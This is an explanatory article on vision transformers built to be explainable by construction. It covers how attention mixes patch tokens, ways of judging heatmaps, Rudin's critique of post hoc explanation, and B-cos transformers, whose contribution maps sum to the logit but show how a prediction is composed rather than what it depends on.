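# Vision transformers designed to be explainable by construction

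## What makes a vision transformer explainable by construction?

A vision transformer (ViT) is an image model that cuts a picture into patches and exchanges information between them through an operation called self-attention. ViTs classify images accurately, but they use millions of multiplications, too many for a person to follow. Most attempts to explain them apply a separate method to a finished model to compute a heatmap, which is called a post hoc explanation. A smaller line of research makes the model "explainable by construction" by changing the model itself so that the explanation consists of quantities it uses to decide. Whether these built-in explanations are more truthful than post hoc heatmaps is an empirical question. The answer depends largely on how transformers mix information between patches, because an internal vector does not keep representing only the patch it came from.

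### From pixels to logits

Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues introduced the vision transformer in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (2020), adapting the architecture from language models with as few changes as possible. The model cuts an image into square patches. An image of height H and width W cut into patches of side P gives N = HW/P² patches, so a 224 × 224 colour image cut into 16 × 16 patches gives 196. Each of these patches holds 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 colour values, which the model multiplies by a learned matrix to get a vector called the patch token. It then adds a learned position vector to each token, since nothing else in the sequence records where the patch was in the image. A class token, which belongs to no patch and gathers information for the final decision, goes at the front of the sequence, bringing the input to 197 vectors.

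Two kinds of block then alternate. An MLP block (multi-layer perceptron: two layers of weights with a nonlinear function between them) processes each token on its own. A self-attention block mixes the tokens. For every pair of tokens i and j it computes a weight, which depends on how well a "query" vector derived from token i matches a "key" vector derived from token j. The weights for each i are positive and add up to 1. Leaving aside normalisation and the split into parallel "heads", the update is

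$$z_i' = z_i + \sum_j a_{ij}\, V z_j$$

where V is another learned matrix. Token i keeps what it had and adds a weighted average of what all the tokens hold, near or far. The "Base" version of the model repeats the pair of blocks 12 times and has 86 million parameters.

After the last block, a classification head turns the class token into one raw score per class, called a logit, and a final function converts the logits into probabilities. In this standard design, the head does not take the 196 patch tokens as input, so information from the bird's beak can affect the scores only if attention has already passed it to the class token.

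### What a heatmap claims

A heatmap colours the parts of an image by their importance for a class. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) treats such maps as claims that some parts of the input matter more to the decision than others. These claims can be tested by erasing the supposedly important part, which should change the decision.

The best-known way to make a heatmap of the image regions that support a prediction is *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016), which was designed for convolutional networks, the dominant image models before transformers. A layer of such a network holds a stack of feature maps, small grids that record where a learned pattern occurs. Grad-CAM computes the gradient of the class score with respect to each feature map and averages it over all positions to get one weight per map. It then adds up the weighted maps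 and sets negative values to zero.

The result is coarse, 14 by 14 cells for a common network of the time. To use the method on a ViT, practitioners usually arrange the patch tokens in their original grid and treat each coordinate of the token vectors as a feature map. In doing so, they assume that the token in row 3, column 5 still represents the patch at that position.

### How a token loses its place

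It often isn't, or isn't only. Suppose a token on the beak draws on a token on the wing in one block, and the wing token had drawn on a patch of water in the block before. The beak token now carries some water. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, made the general point for language models: information from different tokens gets more and more mixed from layer to layer, so that raw attention weights become unreliable as explanations. (They proposed a correction, attention rollout, which multiplies the weights through the layers.)

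Ghiasi, Kazemi and colleagues (2022) showed how far the mixing can go in *What do Vision Transformers Learn?*. They took the classification head of a ViT-Base, which was trained to read the class token, and applied it without further training to single patch tokens from the last layer. On ImageNet, the standard collection of photographs in a thousand classes, the class token gives 84.20% accuracy and a single patch token gives 75.75%, averaged over positions. A token from a corner of the picture is therefore usually enough to identify the animal in the middle, even though the corner patch itself may show only grass.

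That number alone makes the problem look worse than it is. The same experimenters found that patch tokens keep their spatial character through all the earlier layers and that most of the pooling happens in the last block. *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks? (2021)* reports that even in the final block of a larger model, interior tokens resemble the image patch at their own position more than any other patch. But those tokens can still carry a good deal of information from other patches, and a classifier may rely on exactly that information.

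In some models, a few tokens carry little information about their own patch. Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023), in *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, found that around 2% of the patch tokens in DINOv2, a large ViT trained without labels, have vectors about ten times longer than the rest. These outliers are mostly in areas of uniform background. Linear models trained on them are worse at recovering the patch's position (22.8% against 41.7% for ordinary tokens) and its pixels, but much better at recognising the image. On CUB, a dataset of 200 bird species, a classifier reaches 84.9% accuracy from one randomly chosen outlier token and 18.6% from one ordinary token. The network seems to use patches with little content to store information about the whole image. A heatmap that highlights such a token will put a bright spot on, say, empty sky, correctly marking where the information is stored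 even though it came from elsewhere in the image.

Darcet and colleagues added spare tokens, called registers, for this storage, and the outliers disappeared. This may move the difficulty of explaining the model more than remove it. The class token in a ViT is usually thought to select features from the relevant patches, which *Register and [CLS] tokens yield a decoupling of local and global features (2025)* calls the patch integration assumption. With registers, the class token can draw global information from vectors that have no location in the image, and a map over patches cannot show that contribution.

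Ma, Garg and Lucey (2026), in *Vision Transformers Need Separated Local and Global Information Processing*, found one reason the class token concentrates on some background tokens. Attention runs both ways, so patch tokens also attend to the class token and take in a summary of the image. In DINOv2, the affected background tokens begin attending heavily to the class token around layers 13 to 15, their vectors grow sharply a few layers later, and only then does the class token start to concentrate on them. When the researchers blocked patches from attending to the class token, the average length of those vectors fell by 76%, and their share of the class token's attention fell from 0.286 to 0.115. This is good evidence for the mechanism because the intervention did not directly change the class token's own attention weights. However, patches can still exchange information directly, so a patch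 showing a bird's beak can still take in information from the wing.

### Faithfulness, completeness, plausibility, stability

People who call a heatmap "good" may mean any of four things, and a map can have one without the others.

Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation shows what the model's decision depends on. A faithful map may highlight features that seem wrong to a person, because the model may rely on the wrong features. Selvaraju and colleagues trained a network to tell doctors from nurses, and Grad-CAM showed that it relied on faces and hairstyles. Those are poor grounds for identifying a doctor, but they fitted the training pictures, in which 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. When the researchers added male nurses and female doctors to the training set, accuracy on test images rose from 82% to 90%, which suggests that the map had correctly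 shown what the model relied on.

Nobody can observe the dependence directly. As *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations (2026)* points out, researchers judge faithfulness through proxies, which rest on different assumptions and can disagree. Selvaraju and colleagues, for instance, masked patches of an image, recorded how much the class score changed, and compared the changes with the heatmap. Grad-CAM's rank correlation with the masking results was 0.254, which was higher than that of the older methods in the comparison but still low, since 1 would be perfect agreement. Jacovi and Goldberg argue more generally that no explanation simpler than the model can be fully faithful, and that it is more useful to ask how faithful a method is for particular models and inputs.

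An explanation is complete if its contributions add up to the logit. In a linear score such as 2x₁ + 3x₂, the two products are the contributions, and their sum is exactly the score. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks (2017)* defines completeness slightly more generally, with contributions that add up to the difference between the output for the image and the output for a baseline such as a black image. The method it introduces, integrated gradients, satisfies this requirement and is post hoc, so completeness isn't unique to models that are explainable by construction. A complete explanation can also be uninformative. If an explanation of a 9.8 logit credits 0.05 to each of the 196 patches, the sum is exact, but the map doesn't distinguish any patch from the others.

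Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, and visual appeal is part of it. In another experiment by Selvaraju and colleagues, 43 online workers saw visualisations of images that contained two kinds of object and had to name the kind each visualisation was meant to pick out. They were right 44% of the time with guided backpropagation and 53% of the time with another older method, although the experimenters considered guided backpropagation more visually appealing. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that faithfulness tests should not involve human judgement at all, because people who could tell by looking whether a map matched the model's reasoning would not need the map. In the worst case they describe, a judge reads a convincing but unfaithful explanation of a prediction that a defendant will reoffend.

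Stability means that similar images with similar scores get similar explanations. One test adds the same constant to the whole input in a way that leaves the decision unchanged, and a map fails if it shifts noticeably. Passing is weak evidence that a map is a good explanation, since a map that always highlights the centre of the picture would also pass. An explanation should also change when the model's weights are replaced with random numbers. *xAI-CV* (Nguyen, Pham and Vo, 2025), a survey of explanation methods for vision, lists stability among the basic requirements, but also describes tests in which many saliency methods produced much the same heatmap after such a replacement.

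### Rudin's argument and the reply to it

*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) makes the best-known case for building explanations into models. It argues that a separate explanation of a black box must be wrong somewhere, because an explanation that matched the black box everywhere could replace it. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong in a tenth of cases, and the user does not know which ones.

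An explanation can match a model's outputs and still misdescribe how the model computes them. Rudin's example is a model that predicts arrests from age and criminal history. Because race correlates with both, an outside approximation could reproduce the predictions well with a rule about race, which the model never used. Rudin also argues that heatmaps show where in an image a network draws its information but not what it does with it. In one illustration, the heatmaps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" on the same photograph of a dog look nearly identical. Rudin concludes that high-stakes decisions call for models whose form is itself interpretable. For vision, Rudin offers a network that compares parts of an image with learned prototypes and sums the similarities, so the similarities given as an explanation are the ones the model actually computes with.

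The dilemma applies most strongly to explanations that are themselves predictive models, like the arrest rule. Grad-CAM is a summary rather than a predictive model, so it can be useful without being exact, but the worry about not knowing when it misleads remains.

Jacovi and Goldberg raise the more serious objection to Rudin's view, that building an explanation into a model does not guarantee the explanation is faithful. They argue that "inherently interpretable" is a claim that needs checking with the same tests used for post hoc methods. Their cautionary example is attention, whose weights many people took to be self-explanatory. *In Transformer We Trust?* (Mondal and Jagtap, 2026) recounts how experimenters working on language tasks then constructed very different weights that left the predictions virtually unchanged.

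A vision transformer can use the numbers in its explanation and still mislead the user about what they mean. Suppose a prototype model reports a similarity of 0.9 at the beak. The model computed and used that number, so the explanation is real in Rudin's sense. But the user reads it as "the beak looks right", which is true only if the token at the beak describes the beak. When evidence credited to one region came from others, this is called leakage. *Metonymy in vision models undermines attention-based interpretability* (Aniraj, Dantas and colleagues, 2026) found strong leakage within objects in current pretrained ViTs, and *Keeping Parts Honest* (Tomczyk, Collyer-Hoar and Williams, 2026) found that several interpretable classifiers depend on leakage for much of their accuracy.

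The definition also excludes some models that contain their own explainer. Mondal and Jagtap's IA-ViT has a predictor that decides from the class token and a second component, trained alongside it, that learns from the patch tokens to imitate the predictor. The attention map comes from this second component, and the predictor's decision does not depend on that map, however closely the two components agree. Rudin's objection to explanations from outside the model therefore applies to IA-ViT with little change.

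### Four ways to build the explanation in

*Holistically Explainable Vision Transformers* (Böhle, Fritz and Schiele, 2023) introduces B-cos transformers, whose components are all designed so that each logit is an exact sum of pixel contributions. Prototype-based transformers score a class by how closely parts of the image match learned vectors, which usually correspond to patches of training images. Designs with class-specific attention give each class its own query or prompt and use the resulting attention weights as that class's explanation map. Isolated-region designs encode each region with no other patch present, so the evidence credited to a region cannot come from elsewhere in the image.

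## How does a B-cos transformer compute its own heatmap?

A B-cos transformer in effect multiplies an image's pixel values by a matrix to get the logits. The network derives this matrix from the image, so each image has a different one. The heatmap for a class is that class's row of the matrix multiplied by the image, entry by entry. If the network adds no constants, these products always sum to the class's logit, but whether they highlight a recognisable bird or scattered, unrelated pixels depends on training. *B-cos Networks* (Böhle, Fritz and Schiele, 2022) changed the most basic operation of a neural network to try to make heatmaps that both sum to the logit and highlight recognisable objects. The paper started with convolutional networks and left transformers as an open question.

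### The B-cos unit

An ordinary unit in a network multiplies each of its inputs by a weight and adds up the products. For an input vector x and a weight vector w, the result is

$$w^T x = \|w\|\,\|x\|\cos(x,w)$$

where ‖x‖ is the length of x, and the cosine measures how well the two vectors match in direction. It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. The output can therefore be large because the weights are long, because the input is long or because the two match.

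A B-cos unit rules out long weights and makes the match count for more. It rescales the weight vector to length 1, written ŵ, and multiplies the result by a power of the cosine:

$$\text{B-cos}(x;w) = \hat{w}^T x \times |\cos(x,\hat{w})|^{B-1}$$

The designer chooses the exponent B, which is usually 2 in vision models. At B = 1 the extra factor disappears and the unit is linear. Since ŵᵀx equals ‖x‖ times the cosine, the size of the output is ‖x‖ · |cos|ᴮ. A cosine never exceeds 1, so the output never exceeds ‖x‖, the length of the input, and equals it only when the input and weights point in the same direction.

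For example, two units with weights (0.6, 0.8) and (1, 0) might receive the input (3, 4), which has length 5. The first weight vector points in the same direction as the input, so its cosine with the input is 1. The second has a cosine of 0.6. At B = 1, the units output 5 and 3. At B = 2, the first still outputs 5, while the second outputs 3 × 0.6 = 1.8. At B = 2.5, the second unit's output falls to about 1.4.

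### From a stack of layers to a contribution map

Once the input is known, the cosine is just a number, and it can be folded into the weights. At B = 2, the second unit acts on (3, 4) exactly as a linear unit with weights (0.6, 0) would. A whole layer works the same way, with each row of its weight matrix scaled by its own cosine factor. This makes the layer dynamic linear, meaning that its output equals an input-dependent matrix times its input. Multiplying the matrices of L such layers gives a single matrix for the whole network:

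$$f(x) = \tilde{W}_L(a_L)\cdots\tilde{W}_2(a_2)\,\tilde{W}_1(x)\,x = W(x)\,x$$

Here a₂ to a_L are the inputs that the later layers receive.

To extend the example to a second layer at B = 2, the two units pass their outputs (5, 1.8) to a third unit with weights (0.8, 0.6). The weighted sum is 5.08 and the cosine between the weights and the input is about 0.956, so the third unit outputs 5.08 × 0.956 ≈ 4.86. Multiplying each unit's weights by its cosine gives a matrix with rows (0.6, 0.8) and (0.6, 0) for the first layer, and the single row (0.765, 0.574) for the second. Multiplying the second layer's row by the first layer's matrix gives (0.80, 0.61). With the original input (3, 4), the first number contributes 2.41 and the second 2.45, which add up to the output of 4.86.

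The contribution map for class c does this for every value in the image:

$$s_c(x) = [W(x)]_c \odot x$$

The symbol ⊙ means multiplication entry by entry. Adding the results across the colour channels at each pixel gives one number per pixel, positive if the pixel raises the logit and negative if it lowers it. The product can also stop at an earlier layer, to explain a unit inside the network. Böhle and colleagues used this to find units in a convolutional network that responded to wheels, faces and eyes, and several that responded to watermarks. *FaCT* (2025) uses the same identity to explain decisions through learned concepts.

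Computing the map takes one forward and one backward pass, as Groß, Solanki and Wolf (2026) note for graph networks in *B-cos GNNs*. The backward pass has to hold the cosine factors fixed, so the map is not the ordinary gradient times the input. For the unit with weights (1, 0), the contributions at B = 2 are 1.8 and 0. Gradient times input gives about 2.95 and −1.15, which also add up to 1.8. The second input value gets a negative score, despite its weight of zero, because raising it would turn the input away from the weights and lower the cosine, an effect the B-cos map leaves out.

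In *B-cos LM*, Wang, Rao and colleagues (2025) compared the two ways of splitting the sum, using a B-cos version of the language model BERT on a hate-speech task. They masked the words that each explanation ranked highest and measured how much the predicted class's probability fell. The average drop was 59.7 points with the B-cos contributions and 44.9 with gradient times input. This is a good practical reason to prefer the B-cos split, at least for text.

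The extra computation comes from running the network, whether or not it produces a heatmap. Normalising the weights and computing the cosines made the first convolutional B-cos models up to 60% slower than ordinary models of the same size, although Böhle and colleagues expected better code to reduce this.

### Why an exact sum can still be noisy

A ReLU network without bias terms (learned constants that a layer adds to its output) also computes W(x)x, and its contributions also add up exactly to the logit. The ReLU, the standard nonlinear function in convolutional networks, replaces negative numbers with zero. For any given image, each ReLU therefore multiplies its input by either 1 or 0, and these factors fold into the weights just as the cosines do. However, *Holistically Explainable Vision Transformers* describes the resulting maps as very noisy and hard for people to interpret.

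The best weights for telling classes apart need not resemble anything in the picture. Suppose one pixel records an object seen through haze and a second pixel records only haze. If the object adds 1 and the haze adds 4, the input is (5, 4). A linear unit with weights (1, −1) subtracts the haze and correctly outputs 1. But its contributions are 5 and −4, so the heatmap shows a strong negative value at the second pixel, where there is no object. A B-cos unit pointing in the same direction has a cosine of only 0.11 with this input. At B = 2 it outputs about 0.08, compared with a maximum of 6.4 for this input, so training is unlikely to settle on those weights.

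*B-cos Alignment for Inherently Interpretable CNNs and Vision Transformers* (Böhle, Singh and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the difference with clusters of points in a plane. It compares the best weight vectors for recognising the same cluster in two tasks that differ only in the other points. At B = 1, the two vectors were quite different because each described the boundary between the classes. At higher B, they were the same and pointed at the cluster.

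In a deep network, this creates "alignment pressure." Every unit's output is bounded by the length of its input vector, so the network can produce its largest logits only if the weights in every layer align with their inputs. No single weight vector can align with every photograph of a lorikeet, so the weights should settle on patterns that the photographs share.

### The training loss

This pressure exists only if training rewards large logits. The usual loss for classifiers, softmax cross-entropy, depends only on the differences between logits, so logits of 10 and 5 are no better than 3 and −2. B-cos networks use binary cross-entropy instead, which treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question. It converts each logit z into a probability σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). For an image of class y, the loss is

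$$-\log \sigma(z_y) - \sum_{c \neq y} \log\bigl(1-\sigma(z_c)\bigr)$$

The first term keeps falling as the correct logit grows, and better alignment is the main way a B-cos network can make it grow.

The second term is less helpful because it keeps falling as the other logits become more negative, which rewards weights that point away from the image. With a thousand classes, 999 terms reward evidence against a class and one rewards evidence for it. To counter this, Böhle and colleagues added a fixed constant to every logit, log(1/(C − 1)) for C classes, which is about −6.9 for a thousand classes. A logit of zero before the addition then corresponds to a probability of 0.1%, so wrong classes can stay near zero while adding little to the loss, and the right class needs a logit of 6.9 to reach 50%.

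That was not enough for some of their convolutional networks, whose maps highlighted the edges of the image for every class. These networks had learned to use the edges to add a large positive contribution to every class, then use features of the recognised object to subtract from the wrong classes. The maps showed this strategy correctly, but it was hard for people to follow. The team therefore changed the training target for wrong classes from 0 to 1/C, so that the best logit for those classes is exactly zero. After retraining, the maps focused on the objects.

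It is unclear how much binary cross-entropy itself contributes. When Wang and colleagues trained their B-cos BERT with the usual loss instead, the drop after masking the top-ranked words shrank from 59.7 to 49.2 points, which supports the theory. But their other two measures of faithfulness were slightly better with the usual loss. Their results cover one language task, so they don't establish the effect on images.

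### Raising B

Böhle, Fritz and Schiele tested the effect of B using a network of nine convolutional layers on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. Since a stack of layers with B = 1 would be purely linear, they gave each unit two weight vectors and passed on the larger of the two outputs. This operation, MaxOut, makes the network nonlinear at every B while keeping it dynamic linear.

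| B | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| 1.00 | 93.5 |
| 1.25 | 93.8 |
| 1.50 | 93.7 |
| 1.75 | 93.7 |
| 2.00 | 93.2 |
| 2.25 | 92.6 |
| 2.50 | 92.4 |

Accuracy peaked at 93.8% with B = 1.25 and fell to 92.4% at B = 2.5, while localisation improved substantially as B rose. To measure localisation, Böhle and colleagues tiled photographs of different classes into a grid and recorded how much of a class's positive contribution fell on the photograph of that class. Contributions also add up exactly in the network with B = 1, but its maps were worse than those at high B, so the improvement came from alignment.

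The researchers also trained a version with B = 2 and no MaxOut, whose only nonlinearity was the cosine factor, and it reached 91.5%. Larger values of B make training harder because every imperfect match shrinks the signal, which can fade to nothing in a deep stack. To train these networks, the researchers had to multiply each layer's output by a fixed constant.

Raising B does not always improve the explanations. In Wang and colleagues' language models, going from B = 1 to B = 1.5 raised the share of positive evidence credited to the right passage of a combined text from 70.2% to 77.6%. But on their masking test, the explanations were best at about B = 1.5 and got worse above that. At high B, most words scored close to zero, so the scores no longer ranked those words well. The model with B = 2.5 also relied more on meaningless markers at the start and end of the text. Vision models may tolerate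 a higher B because an image has many more pixels than a sentence has words, but nobody has shown that this is the reason.

### The transformer, part by part

There are two main designs for a B-cos transformer, both from 2023. The holistic design, from *Holistically Explainable Vision Transformers*, rebuilds nearly every part of the model. The journal design, from *B-cos Alignment*, stays closer to a standard ViT. Both make each part dynamic linear so that the parts multiply into one matrix:

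$$W(x) = W^{\text{Class}} \left(\prod_{l=1}^{L} W^{\text{MLP}}_l\, W^{\text{Att}}_l\right) W^{\text{Tokens}}$$

In the holistic design, each part must also meet three requirements that maintain the pressure on weights to align with the input. Its output must be bounded, and must reach the bound only when weights and input align. The length of its output must also carry through to the final logits, so that no later step can make up for poor alignment by rescaling the output.

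**Tokens.** In the simplest case, a B-cos layer replaces the linear layer that turns patches into tokens. The holistic design instead takes its tokens from the first 13, 38 or 87 layers of a pretrained B-cos convolutional network, DenseNet-121. In its main experiments those layers stayed frozen while the transformer was trained, so the results are for hybrids in which convolutions had already extracted many of the features.

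Böhle and colleagues trained some transformers directly on image patches and others with a "stem" of four convolutional layers before the first attention block. The stem made the heatmaps more coherent, less sparse and more stable when the researchers shifted an image diagonally by up to four pixels. They suggest that without the stem, attention in the first blocks mixes patches that look alike but belong to different things. For example, a small grey patch could be part of a pavement or an elephant, and the convolutions help the model tell them apart by adding information about the patch's surroundings.

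Self-attention is already dynamic linear. The weights aᵢⱼ in its sum Σⱼ aᵢⱼVzⱼ depend on the image in a complicated way. Once the network has computed them, though, they are fixed numbers, and the rest is multiplication by a matrix. Every block also adds the token's previous content, which amounts to adding the identity matrix to that matrix.

The map can therefore trace evidence to its source pixels even after tokens have been mixed. If the beak token takes in content from a token on the water, the matrix product attributes that content to the water's pixels, whereas a heatmap over the final tokens would attribute it to the beak. The map does not include the pixels' influence on the attention weights themselves.

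However, ordinary attention does not meet the three requirements. The attention weights are bounded, but the value matrix V and the projection matrix U, which combines the outputs of the parallel heads, can grow without limit, so a block can produce a large output without matching its input. The holistic design replaces both V and U with B-cos transforms.

A different problem comes from LayerNorm, which a standard transformer applies before each attention block. LayerNorm subtracts the mean of a token's entries, divides by their standard deviation, then multiplies by a learned scale and adds a learned constant. The division erases the token's length, and with it the penalty for a poor match in the previous layer. But removing LayerNorm entirely would hurt training, because without it the attention weights easily become all-or-nothing, and training can then no longer adjust them. The holistic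 design therefore normalises only the tokens used to compute the queries and keys, and leaves the values as they are. LayerNorm's learned constants can then affect the attention weights, but they add nothing directly to the output.

Böhle and colleagues tested these changes separately. With LayerNorm in its usual place, the token vectors in one model were about 100,000 times longer than the updates that attention added to them, so attention barely affected the result and did not learn structured patterns. Moving LayerNorm brought the two to a similar scale and improved accuracy, especially on the shallower convolutional backbones. Replacing linear V and U with B-cos versions at B = 2 then made little further difference to accuracy.

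The journal design replaces only U and keeps the queries, keys and values linear. The journal paper reports that this worked best and suggests that linear projections may work better with the softmax, the function that produces the attention weights. The small effect in the earlier test makes this a reasonable simplification.

The journal design also keeps normalisation layers but removes their learned biases. Subtracting the mean is linear, and dividing by the standard deviation only scales the token by a number that is fixed for a given image. A learned bias would add to the logits without coming from any pixel, so the pixel contributions would no longer sum to the logits.

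Böhle and colleagues trained small convolutional B-cos networks on CIFAR-10 with these constants left in, and measured how much of the gap between the top two classes came from them. With some kinds of normalisation, including the popular BatchNorm, the constants accounted for most of the gap, so a pixel map for such a network would miss much of what decided between the two classes. With the kind that corresponds to normalisation in ViTs, the constants seemed to shift the result towards the runner-up.

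Removing the constants restores the sum, but normalisation still erases the token lengths. This may be one reason B-cos networks with normalisation still tended to rely on negative evidence on ImageNet and needed the 1/C training targets.

The holistic design replaces the two linear layers of each MLP block with B-cos layers that use MaxOut. It removes the normalisation and the nonlinear function between the layers (GELU, a smooth variant of ReLU). MaxOut doubles the number of weights and clearly helped the smallest transformers, but the larger ones did about as well without it.

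The holistic design's classifier averages all the tokens and applies one more B-cos layer with one output per class. It then scales the results and adds the same constant, about −4.6, to every logit. The contributions add up to the logit before this constant is added, and the constant doesn't change the differences between the classes' logits.

Attention rollout keeps only the attention matrices from the full product, averaged over heads, and in effect replaces everything else with the identity matrix. Its map has token resolution. The map is the same for every class because the attention weights are, and it can't show evidence against a class because those weights are never negative. W(x) has a separate row for each class, can show evidence against that class, and has pixel resolution.

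*B-cosification* (Arya, Rao and colleagues, 2024) showed that existing convolutional networks and ViTs can be converted into B-cos models, so designers don't have to train each one from scratch.

### Showing the weights in colour

B-cos networks receive each pixel as six numbers instead of three:

$$[r,\ g,\ b,\ 1-r,\ 1-g,\ 1-b]$$

In the usual encoding, a black pixel is (0, 0, 0) and contributes zero whatever its weights are, so a network trained to produce large outputs would favour bright regions. With six channels (r, g, b, 1−r, 1−g, 1−b), each pixel's values add up to 3, and dark regions can contribute as much as bright ones.

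The extra channels also make it possible to recover a pixel's colour from its direction. In the usual encoding, a nearly black pixel (0.001, 0, 0) points in the same direction as pure red (1, 0, 0). With six channels they become (0.001, 0, 0, 0.999, 1, 1) and (1, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1), which point in different directions. Alignment pressure acts on the direction of the weights, so weights that line up with the input at a pixel encode its colour.

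To display the weights, the researchers rescale each pair to add up to 1. For example, weights of 0.4 for red and 0.1 for "not red" become a red value of 0.8. Pixels with longer weight vectors appear more opaque. The result often looks like a cut-out of the object, although it comes from the weights and not from masking the photograph.

These colour pictures show only the pixels that contribute positively to a class. The contribution map also shows the pixels that count against it, usually with positive values in red and negative ones in blue.

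A heatmap's colour scale can mislead. Böhle and colleagues made heatmaps for four classes in a composite image of a black swan, a forklift, a digital clock and a lion. The positive contributions added up to 13.6 for the swan and only 3.3 for the forklift. When each map had its own colour scale, the forklift evidence looked much stronger than it was. On a shared scale, it looked weaker. Heatmaps are usually drawn with separate scales, which hides this difference even though the exact values contain it.

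### Position, and the part of the sum no pixel gets

Böhle and colleagues left the standard ViT's position vectors out of the holistic design because a B-cos unit responds strongly only when it matches its whole input. If the input is content plus position, the unit may learn to match a beak in the upper left and respond less to the same beak elsewhere.

Instead, the holistic design puts position into the attention weights. Each head learns a table M with one entry for every pair of tokens. If S holds the usual scores from queries and keys, the new attention weights are

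$$A = \text{softmax}(S) \times \text{softmax}(M)$$

with the two multiplied entry by entry. Suppose a token's content scores divide its attention equally between two others, 0.5 each, and the learned prior is 0.9 for the nearer one and 0.1 for the farther one. The resulting weights are 0.45 and 0.05. They no longer add up to 1, so the signal shrinks, and the designers compensated by scaling up the layers' outputs by a further factor of 10.

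This multiplicative prior gave significantly better accuracy than adding M to the scores before the softmax or using ordinary position vectors. The researchers saw no significant benefit from it in preliminary tests on conventional ViTs, which fits their view that position vectors are a particular problem for B-cos units. The prior also keeps the contribution map complete, because it changes how much each token passes on without adding content of its own.

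The journal design goes back to adding position vectors. Its first block receives X + E, where X is the tokens computed from the image and E is the position vectors. The later layers multiply both by the same matrix, so part of each logit comes from E and cannot be attributed to any pixel. If a logit of 10 consisted of 8.5 from the image and 1.5 from the position vectors, the pixel map would add up to 8.5.

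Böhle and colleagues acknowledge that explanations in terms of the image alone are therefore incomplete. They report that the position vectors did not make the maps less interpretable in their experiments, and they leave designs without them to future work. But a map can localise objects well and still omit part of the logit. The multiplicative prior is one way to avoid this gap, although its designers tested it only in transformers that took their tokens from a convolutional network. Users of the journal design could also report the position vectors' contribution as a separate number, which would make the sum exact again and show how much of the logit the heatmap omits.

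## Does an exact sum of contributions show what the decision depends on?

Even when a B-cos transformer's contribution map accounts for every part of a logit, including the share from the position vectors, it shows only the logit's composition, or how the network put it together. Users often want to know about dependence, meaning whether the logit would have changed if something had hidden the beak or if there had been grass instead of water.

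In an ordinary linear model, an input's contribution equals the amount the score drops when that input is set to zero. If the score is 2x₁ + 3x₂, for example, setting x₁ to zero lowers it by 2x₁. But a B-cos network computes W(x)x, where the matrix W(x) also depends on the image, so changing one pixel changes what every other pixel contributes.

An exact sum of contributions shows how a prediction is composed, but it doesn't establish what the decision depends on. Böhle and colleagues write that W(x) "faithfully summarises" the model's computations. Groß and colleagues go further and call the faithfulness of their B-cos graph networks "established by construction", because each prediction splits exactly into the reported contributions. Both statements are true if faithfulness means showing how the prediction is composed.

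### Two tokens competing for attention

Suppose an attention head combines two tokens with values 4 and 8, and gives them weights of 0.75 and 0.25. Its output is 0.75 × 4 + 0.25 × 8 = 5, with contributions of 3 and 2. If the first token is masked and the remaining weight is renormalized to 1, the output rises to 8 rather than falling to 2, even though that token made the larger contribution.

But attention weights always add up to 1, so removing the first token gives the second all the attention and raises the output to 8. The first token made a positive contribution, yet its presence lowered the output by taking attention away from a token with a higher value.

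More generally, removing a token with weight a and value v from a head with output o changes the output by

$$\frac{a\,(o - v)}{1-a}$$

A token with attention weight a and value v contributes av, which is positive whenever v is positive. But removing the token lowers the head's output only if v is above the current output, and raises it if v is below. The effect is much smaller when attention is spread widely. Removing a token with a weight of 0.75 multiplies the other weights by four, while removing one with a weight of 0.01 raises them by about 1%.

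The contribution of 3 does correctly predict what happens if the first token's value drops to zero and the weights stay the same. Painting a patch grey would normally change both its value and its weight. The table is calculated on the assumption that the grey patch has a value of zero and receives as much attention as the other token.

| Change to the first token | Attention weights | Output |
|---|---|---|
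| None | 0.75 and 0.25 | 5 |
| Value set to zero, weights held fixed | 0.75 and 0.25 | 2 |
| Patch painted grey | 0.5 and 0.5 | 4 |
| Token removed | 1 for the second token | 8 |

### Why attention went where it did

The contribution map takes the attention weights as given, so it can miss a model's reliance on the background. Suppose a bird classifier attends to the beak only when there is water nearby. The map attributes the beak token's evidence to the beak's pixels, but does not show that the water directed attention there. A user would see a reassuring heatmap centred on the bird, yet if someone replaced the water with grass, attention would go elsewhere and the logit could collapse.

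A heatmap also has no obvious way to show this influence. An attention score is the product of a query from one token and a key from another, so it depends on a pair of regions, while a heatmap gives each pixel a single number.

Groß and colleagues' graph networks have a similar limitation. They built a dataset of molecules containing a benzene ring with two halogen atoms. The nine classes combine the kind of halogen (chlorine, fluorine or bromine) with the two atoms' positions on the ring, which only the graph's connections encode. The B-cos network classified the test molecules perfectly, and its highest-scoring atoms matched the relevant ones almost exactly, with an overlap of 0.96 out of 1. But its map scores only atoms, not the connections between them, even though moving a halogen around the ring changes the class without changing which atoms are present.

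### Holding the matrix fixed

The cosine factors in B-cos units cause the same problem even without attention. Given the input (3, 4), the earlier unit with weights (1, 0) and B = 2 outputs 1.8, with contributions of 1.8 and 0. Setting the second input to zero aligns the input with the weights and raises the output to 3. The second input was therefore lowering the output by 1.2, even though its contribution was 0.

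Wróbel, Gairola and colleagues (2026), in *DAVE*, a method for explaining ViTs, give a general formula for the difference. If a layer multiplies its input X by an input-dependent matrix L(X), the derivative of its output F has two terms:

$$D_X F = L(X) + \bigl(D_X L(X)(\cdot)\bigr)X$$

L(X) is the matrix used to compute the contribution map, and the other term measures how L(X) changes with the input. That term is zero for an ordinary linear layer, but generally not for attention. Wróbel and colleagues therefore warn that L(X) is "not a local sensitivity descriptor".

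The two terms can cancel. In the two-token example, suppose that a small increase in the first token's value raises its attention score, before the softmax, by the same amount. The first term is then 0.75 and the second is −0.75. Raising the value from 4 to 4.1 leaves the output at about 5.00, although the map attributes 3 of the 5 to that token.

Wróbel and colleagues leave out the second term because it can make heatmaps unstable under tiny changes to the image. This is reasonable for explaining composition. With the term included, the heatmaps would show the effect of very small changes, which can differ greatly from the effect of hiding a whole region.

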